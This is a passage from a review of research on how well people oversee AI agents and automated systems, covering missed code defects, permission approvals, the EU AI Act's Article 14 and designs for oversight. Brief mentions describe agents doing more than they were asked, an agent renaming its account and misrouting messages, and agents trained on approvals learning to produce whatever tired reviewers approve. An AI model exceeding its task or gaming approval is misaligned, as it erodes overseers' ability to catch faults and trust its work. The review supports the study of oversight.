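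Programming skill helped. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Only seven participants described themselves as advanced, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well experts would do. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

A visible failure may have made participants more careful for a short time. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and the tasks in the two groups were not equally difficult, although the gap in resolution rates remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The paper's overall results also imply 14 resolved defects across the two groups, not 13. If the missing one belongs to the smaller group, the gap is no longer statistically significant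 (Fisher's exact test). The result is a reason to run a larger experiment, but weak evidence that people's caution fades after one correct task.

After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their programs had performed. Participants then resolved 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They checked about as often as before, and their confidence barely changed, but they recognized defects more often. They may have learned from the results that the agent's work contained hidden faults, or they may have become more familiar with the tasks.

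The code was faulty in two thirds of the tasks, so the study did not test how people check an agent that rarely fails. If the low-prevalence effect also applies to code, people would miss a larger share of faults when checking such an agent. The results also don't include false alarms on correct code, so they can't separate poor sensitivity from a conservative criterion. The tasks were short, and one participant said the work felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks, so this weakness is common.

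### Plausible steps and better displays

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found similar problems with everyday tasks. They asked participants to use the browser agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it instead, and only three participants noticed.

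In a second study, 12 people judged answers the agent had already produced, using different summaries of its work. They identified 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of requirements and of assumptions the agent had made. Each summary came with different questions, so the difference may partly reflect how hard the questions were. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps seemed reasonable. But an agent can follow reasonable steps and still misread a price, which a flowchart of those steps won't show.

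The researchers then built a display around requirements and assumptions and tested it on 12 people. Participants found errors faster than with the original display but were not meaningfully more accurate overall, though a modest gain in accuracy could easily go undetected in such a small sample. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. This is a concern because a confident checker has little reason to look again.

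### Physicians reviewing AI drafts

Professionals also miss errors in AI-written text. In 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-generated draft reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Each was missed by at least 13 of the 20, and only one physician corrected all four, yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

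This was a simulation, so no patient would have received the replies. But more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, so the rarity of faulty drafts can't be the main explanation. The figures don't show whether the drafts made the replies worse, because physicians who write from scratch also make mistakes. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes six AI drafts that left something out. When physicians wrote notes on the same cases themselves, 58% of the notes omitted the same item.

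The physicians in that study did better with an invented detail. Five of the six removed a splint and a dressing that one draft recorded but nobody had applied. *For the record*, a review of AI tools for clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Transcription errors are probably easier to catch than errors in replies to patients, because a reviewer can compare the text with what someone said. A physician checking a reply may have to search the medical record.

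The same review suggests that omissions are especially hard to notice, because nothing on the page looks wrong. However, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians in a planted-error study by Biro's group caught omissions about as often as factual errors. AI systems that check clinical notes did much worse on omissions. Fox and colleagues measured how often such a system rated a flawed note below the correct version, where guessing would give 0.5. The results for eight designs ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but from 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. An AI reviewer would therefore be a poor backup for a physician who had missed an omission.

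### How often people approve an agent's requests

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. In Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The high approval rate doesn't show that users miss threats, because most of the requests are probably safe. To measure misses, someone has to plant dangerous requests and see how often users approve them.

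Anthropic had a research vendor test whether people reviewing an AI agent's permission requests would refuse a dangerous one. The 1,053 paid testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. About 17% of those who saw it early in the session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen 50 or more requests.

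Anthropic published these results to promote an automatic replacement for human approval, and the testers were not protecting their own files. The people who reached their fiftieth request may have been the ones who approved requests fastest, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that individuals became less careful. Even so, the detection rate was strikingly low for commands that were supposed to be obviously dangerous.

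The testers' false-alarm rate would help explain why they refused so few dangerous commands. If they refused 3% of harmless requests, the same share that ordinary users refuse overall, their sensitivity (d′) would be about 0.8 and their criterion about 1.5. That would mean they were poor at recognizing dangerous commands and very reluctant to refuse. But the same figures could come from a few careful readers and many people who clicked without reading.

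An agent's request for permission may not contain enough information for the user to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request was uninformative. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code that file contains, so reading the request more carefully doesn't help unless the user also opens the file.

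Approval also seems to become more common as people review more of an agent's work. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined 11,429 reviews of AI agents' code by 400 people, each of whom had done at least ten. It reports rising approval and declining scrutiny. Approval should also rise if the agents improve or reviewers learn which ones to trust, so these records alone can't show that people missed more faults.

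### How long checking is worthwhile

Brief checking isn't always careless, as the dispute over complacency showed, so there has to be some standard for how much is enough. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, adapts a model from the mathematics of searching for hidden objects. It describes a person who decides in advance how long to check a draft and wants to lose as little time as possible overall. The model uses five quantities:

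- *V* is the number of minutes spent checking.
- *q* is the probability that the draft contains a fault.
- *κ* (kappa) is the average number of minutes it takes to find a fault that is there.
- *R* is the number of minutes needed to repair a fault found during checking.
- *c* is the number of minutes lost later if a fault escapes. This *c* is a cost, not the criterion of signal detection theory.

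The chance of finding an existing fault within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). The early minutes therefore find the most, and each later minute finds less. Finding a fault saves *c* − *R* minutes, so the next minute of checking saves on average

q × (c − R) / κ × e^(−V/κ)

minutes. The checker should stop when this falls to one minute, the cost of continuing. Solving for *V* gives the best checking time:

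V = κ ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R)

The threshold *q*† is the fault rate below which checking takes more time than it saves. If κ is 5 minutes, *R* is 10 and *c* is 600, then *q*† is 5/590, or about 0.85%. The table applies the model to these values. The last two columns describe someone who believes the agent is ten times as reliable as it is.

| Drafts with a fault | Best checking time | Drafts with an escaped fault | Checking time with tenfold over-trust | Escaped faults with tenfold over-trust |
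|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 min | 0.5% | 0 min | 0.5% |
| 2% | 4.3 min | 0.85% | 0 min | 2% |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 0.85% | 0.8 min | 8.5% |
| 30% | 17.8 min | 0.85% | 6.3 min | 8.5% |

As long as checking is worthwhile, 0.85% of drafts still have a fault after checking, however good the agent is. A better agent saves checking time but does not make the final work more reliable until its fault rate falls below the threshold. The checker also misses a larger share of faults as they become rarer, from about 3% when 30% of drafts are faulty to 42% when 2% are. This is similar to the low-prevalence effect, although this checker makes no mistake in judgment.

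When more than 8.5% of drafts are faulty, a person who trusts the agent ten times too much saves about 12 minutes per draft but misses ten times as many faults. Including the time lost to those faults, the person loses an average of 33.5 minutes per draft. Someone who trusts the agent ten times too little loses only about seven minutes, so it is safer to underestimate the agent than to overestimate it.

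People need to know the fault rate before they can safely stop checking. Lijo calculates that someone would need to see 352 drafts in a row without a fault to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%. This assumes that the examiner finds every fault. An examiner who caught only a third of them, as the physicians did, would need about 1,060 apparently clean drafts in a row.

The model's weakest assumption is that a checker who keeps looking will eventually find the fault. In the coding experiment, many participants ran checks that could not have revealed the defect, no matter how often they repeated them. The model also assumes that each draft has at most one fault and that checkers never raise false alarms.

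Lijo tested two of its predictions, but only on AI reviewers. A Claude model could look up nine figures in short financial briefs and was told the cost of each lookup and each missed error. When 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure and the reviewer was told so, it missed none. When it was told 3% instead, it made about seven fewer lookups, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, which fits the prediction about over-trust. But in a separate test at several fault rates, 96% of reviews checked either everything or nothing, whereas the predicted change was gradual. People seldom know these costs so exactly and may behave differently.

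### Which causes researchers have observed

The most direct evidence in these studies is for reliance on automation. One participant in the coding experiment assumed the program was correct because it had passed the automatic checks. In a question-answering experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw an AI system's suggestions on difficult questions adopted wrong answers more often than not. But few of these studies compare people checking an AI's work with people checking the same work from a colleague, so some misses may come from the difficulty of reviewing anyone's work.

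Participants also sometimes misread what they found. They produced evidence of a silent defect in 35 tasks but failed to recognize it in five of them. The effect of a long session is less certain. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after many requests, which could reflect lapses, a more conservative criterion for refusing, or differences between the testers.

Inattentional blindness in people checking AI agents' work is still an inference from studies of radiologists, police officers and CCTV operators. Participants in the coding and browser studies knew they were supposed to check the agent's work. A closer parallel to the studies of inattentional blindness would be a programmer who, while checking whether a new feature works, overlooks an unrelated file the agent has changed. Such cases could well arise, because practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents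 that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked.

The effect of rare faults is also inferred, mainly from studies of images, such as the blood cell experiments that Epping and colleagues reanalyzed. Anthropic's testers each saw one dangerous command among many requests, but no comparison group saw such commands often. A direct test with code would take a lot of participants' time. If only 1% of programs were faulty, researchers would need about 7,100 tasks to observe 71 silent defects. At about six minutes a task, 36 participants would each have to work for roughly 20 hours.

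## Legal duties and working arrangements for human overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will soon require people to oversee many AI systems, although there is little direct evidence on how well they can do it. The Act entered into force in August 2024.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in areas such as employment, policing, border control and access to essential services. Annex I lists product safety laws, and AI in a product they cover, such as a medical device, can also be high-risk. A coding agent that does ordinary programming falls under neither annex, so Article 14 will probably not apply to most people who check such agents.

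According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
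- disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely, with a button or something similar.

These duties fall mainly on the *provider*, usually the company that develops the system. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that the *deployer*, the organization that uses the system, must assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of the system's errors that these staff must catch.

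The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition on CCTV. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

None of this applies yet. The rules for Annex III systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. The rules for Annex I systems now take effect on 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said that technical standards and national supervision were not ready. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The regulation also weakened a separate training duty.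 Organizations must take measures to help their staff learn about AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff know enough about it.

### How people perform these duties

Experiments on people working with AI and older automation give some idea of how hard each duty is.

| Ability in Article 14 | What people did |
|---|---|
| Detect malfunctions | Mammogram readers found 39% of the cancers their AI had missed, compared with 71% when they worked without AI |
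| Remain aware of automation bias | Students who learned about it followed a third fewer wrong instructions, but still overlooked events the aid had failed to announce |
| Interpret the output | People who knew how accurate their cancer-marking software was missed as many cancers as those who didn't |
| Override the output | Very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating in 54.5% of cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong |
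| Stop the system | 13.6% of paid testers refused an AI agent's dangerous command |

All the participants in these studies were free to disagree with the machine. They mostly failed because they didn't notice a reason to, and a stop button doesn't help an overseer who hasn't noticed a problem. Oversight can still be useful, since Article 14 aims to "prevent or minimise" risks and an overseer who catches a third of the failures does reduce those risks. But a deployer who expects the overseer to catch nearly all the failures will probably be disappointed.

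The duty to remain aware of automation bias is especially hard to assess. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee ligament injuries from MRI scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This figure would rise if the AI prevented many errors of other kinds, because it is a share of errors rather than of all diagnoses.

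Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this duty will be difficult to enforce and that the law's focus on providers neglects causes of automation bias in the system's design and the setting where people use it. For example, a provider can warn users about over-reliance, but the deployer decides how many cases those users must review in an hour.

There is also no agreed test of whether oversight is effective, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out. Technical standards may eventually supply one, but most were in preparation in May 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). One possible test is to plant faults among ordinary outputs at a realistic rate and count the overseers' hits and false alarms.

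### Oversight as cover for flawed systems

Some critics think oversight rules can do harm. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies on how officials should oversee algorithms. Some of these policies restrict fully automated decisions, some protect officials' discretion to depart from an algorithm's advice, and others call for "meaningful" human involvement.

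Green argues that most research shows people can't do what these policies ask. They often follow an algorithm's mistakes and override its correct decisions. Promising human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt an algorithm that nobody would trust on its own. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who was supposed to be in control.

In one of Green's examples, Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief and the companies behind the software blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators could have been more careful, but Green holds the people who chose such a system more responsible.

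Another example is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling on COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court let judges consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score that never changes a sentence can't improve sentencing and is therefore pointless.

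Green would require agencies to publish evidence that an algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works, then obtain public approval before using the algorithm. He accepts that better design could improve oversight. But even a perfect overseer would only correct the algorithm's errors, which would not address the concerns of someone who objects to police facial recognition however accurate it is.

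Green's evidence is strongest on whether people catch a machine's mistakes, and weaker on whether people and machines work well together. He mentions child welfare staff in Pennsylvania who overrode many of a screening tool's errors. In the Swedish MASAI trial, radiologists with AI found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it. However, a good combined result may come mostly from the AI, so it can justify using the AI without showing that the person is an effective safeguard against its failures.

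The AI Act partly answers the worry about legitimacy. Article 14 aims oversight particularly at risks that remain after a system has met the Act's other requirements. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not remove a system from the high-risk category, so a company can't avoid the other rules by hiring a reviewer. The Act does less to address Green's point about blame, because the deployer must still name an overseer, who is an obvious person to accuse after a failure.

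### Jobs built around the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues agree that people often oversee AI agents badly, but they attribute this largely to how companies build and deploy the agents. Users have to pursue their own goals, approve the agent's actions and judge whether those actions are safe, while the agent produces text faster than they can read it. The paper argues that this work also erodes the skills it requires.

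Careless approvals could make the agents worse. If a developer treats approval as a sign of success and trains the agents on it, the agents may learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim.

Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to the software and the job. Agents would ask for approval only where a decision needs human judgment, and would present related actions together. Employers would schedule breaks, have people regularly do the work without AI, and stop rewarding sheer output. They would also avoid appointing an overseer who benefits from approving the agent's work. Some of these measures have the advantage of not depending on people noticing their own inattention. For example, an enforced break can help someone who doesn't feel tired.

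Mitchell and colleagues respond to three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that search engine users evaluate pages, while agent users are asked to authorize actions, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. The second is that better explanations of the agent's behavior will be enough. They reply that explanations can be wrong or make people trust the agent too much, and that no display can fix an exhausting schedule. The third is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They doubt that agents will ever be perfect, and note that current laws and safety frameworks already depend on oversight.

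The paper is a review with proposals, so it doesn't show how much these changes would help. The claim that using agents erodes people's skills rests partly on self-reports and early studies, and the Polish colonoscopy study, the best evidence from medicine, was not randomized. But most of the proposals would be worth testing even if overseers were only distracted rather than losing skills. The paper acknowledges that some have drawbacks. Tracking how quickly people approve requests is a form of workplace surveillance, and users may dislike software that makes them think harder.

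*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes what an overseer needs before such changes can work. The relevant information has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it, interpret it correctly, and have the authority, skill and time to intervene. Giving people responsibility without these conditions creates an illusion of control.

Gaube and colleagues also recommend oversight at several levels. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct individual AI reports while a safety officer follows the software's results over weeks and could notice a gradual decline that no single case would reveal. They applied their framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The exercise exposed some unclear responsibilities but did not test whether overseers catch more errors.

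### Machines for routine watching

Sharpe and Tyndall, in *Designing for human attention*, recommend that machines do continuous monitoring and people do tasks that require context and judgment. They describe a New York train driver who fell into a "daze" in 2013 and failed to slow down for a curve, causing a derailment that killed four people. They consider such a lapse inevitable and place the real fault with a system that depended on it never happening.

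This argument is most convincing for brief events, because an observer can miss the threat in a single lapse of attention. Sharpe and Tyndall overstate it in saying that detection invariably declines over time, because English mammogram readers showed no clear decline over two hours.

Machine monitoring may suit AI agents' work because evidence of a fault is often already in the logs. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analyzed 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The original fault typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run. In another run, an agent that was supposed to ask a colleague a question renamed its own account after the colleague, sent the question to someone else and waited 81 turns for a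 reply.

Wang and colleagues conclude that an independent checker reading the unused evidence could have caught most of the failures. They didn't run such a checker, and they used an AI model to do the analysis. Because they studied only failed runs, they also couldn't estimate how many false alarms the checker would raise on successful ones.

As Bainbridge objected, someone still has to notice when the monitor fails. Having a person check the outputs it clears is a poor solution. If one in 1,000 of those outputs is faulty, even a perfect reviewer who checks 500 at random has a 61% chance of finding no faults. Testing the monitor with planted faults is more informative. If it catches 90 out of 100, its true hit rate for faults of that kind is probably between 83% and 94%. The test provides little information about kinds of faults that nobody thought to plant.

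Article 14 seems to allow this division of labor. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts it with the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" and so seems to require a person in each decision. An overseer under Article 14 can supervise a system and intervene when necessary without taking part in every decision. It is harder to say how effective the supervision must be, since there is no agreed measure of "safe enough."

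### Arrangements matched to causes

A working arrangement can reduce misses only if it addresses their cause. The table shows the main options and how far researchers have tested them on people overseeing AI.

| Cause of misses | Arrangement | Evidence from people overseeing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lapses | Breaks and rotation | Proposed; short breaks help in other monitoring tasks |
| Reliance on automation | Giving an answer before seeing the AI's | Tested; novices missed fewer cancers |
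| Reliance on automation | Regular work without AI | Proposed; manual work helped people supervising older automation |
| Conservative criterion for rare faults | Known test faults with feedback | Little tested; similar practice helped cytologists and new airport officers |
| Attentional set | A separate, open-ended look | Proposed |
| Ambiguous or missing evidence | Better evidence, such as a list of the agent's assumptions | Tested; mixed results |

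Rotation brings in someone whose attention is fresh, but it won't help a programmer who doesn't know which test would expose a defect. It also has a drawback when the work is continuous, because the newcomer must first find out what the agent has been doing. Bainbridge describes plant operators who came in early for this reason.

Test faults mainly make people readier to report a problem. Suppose five of every 1,000 outputs are faulty, the overseer's sensitivity (d′) is 2, and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. The formula for the best criterion (c) then gives 1.15, at which the overseer misses 56% of the faults. If the employer adds 50 test faults and the overseer takes them as seriously as real ones, the best c falls to −0.05 and the miss rate to 15%. The overseer then misses 0.7 real faults on average instead of 2.8, but raises 170 false alarms instead of 16. This is worthwhile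 only if the employer considers a miss much more than 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Someone also has to remove the test faults before anyone uses the outputs.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest using missed test faults to trigger a break, rotation or retraining. That could help if the overseer has become inattentive, but a break won't help if the fault was hard to see in the evidence provided.

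A second person could examine everything an agent changed without first being told what the task was. This person might notice an altered file that the main reviewer overlooked while checking a new feature, but would be less able to judge whether the feature was right, so this open-ended check has to supplement the main review.

When the evidence is ambiguous, the overseer needs new evidence, such as the original source of a figure. Listing the agent's assumptions helped browser-agent users in one study but did not clearly help in the next.

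### What a second reviewer adds

If either of two reviewers can raise the alarm, a threat goes undetected only when both miss it. If each misses 30% of threats, independently of the other, both will miss 9% (0.3 × 0.3).

Real threats differ in difficulty, though. Suppose half are hard and half are easy, and each reviewer misses hard threats 50% of the time and easy ones 10% of the time. Each still misses 30% overall. But both miss a hard threat 25% of the time and an easy one 1% of the time, so together they miss 13%.

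In general, let m₁ and m₂ be the two reviewers' chances of missing a particular threat. If chance alone decides whether each of them misses it, then averaged over all threats,

joint miss rate = average(m₁) × average(m₂) + covariance(m₁, m₂)

The covariance is positive when the same threats are hard for both reviewers and negative when each tends to catch what the other misses. In the example it is 0.04, which raises the joint miss rate from 9% to 13%.

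| Which threats are hard | Each reviewer misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| All equally hard | 30% | 9% |
| The same half for both reviewers | 30% | 13% |
| A different half for each reviewer | 30% | 5% |
| The same 30% invisible to both, the rest obvious | 30% | 30% |

A second reviewer is therefore most useful if they have different expertise, instructions or evidence. Showing both reviewers the same AI advice could make the second reviewer less useful. In the British mammogram experiment, the median reader working alone missed 29% of the cancers that the AI missed, while the median reader using the AI missed 61%. If all those cancers were equally hard to detect, two independent readers would both miss about 8% of them without the AI and 37% with it. Differences in difficulty would raise both figures.

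As with the blood cell labels, letting any one person raise the alarm also adds false alarms. Someone has to examine the alarms, and any real threat they dismiss is still missed.

Reviewers may also try less hard when they know someone else will check. Gaube and colleagues identified this risk in their hiring example, where two overseers shared responsibility. If their errors were independent, two reviewers would each have to miss more than 55% of threats before they did worse together than one reviewer who misses 30%. That threshold is lower if both miss the same threats.

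The two-person rule for biometric identification works the same way, with a false match as the threat. Either reviewer can prevent a wrongful action by refusing to confirm the match. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 30% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will confirm the same false match in 9% of cases. Their errors probably won't be independent, because a false match often involves two people who look alike, and the same resemblance may fool both reviewers. Separate verification at least keeps one reviewer's opinion from influencing the other's.
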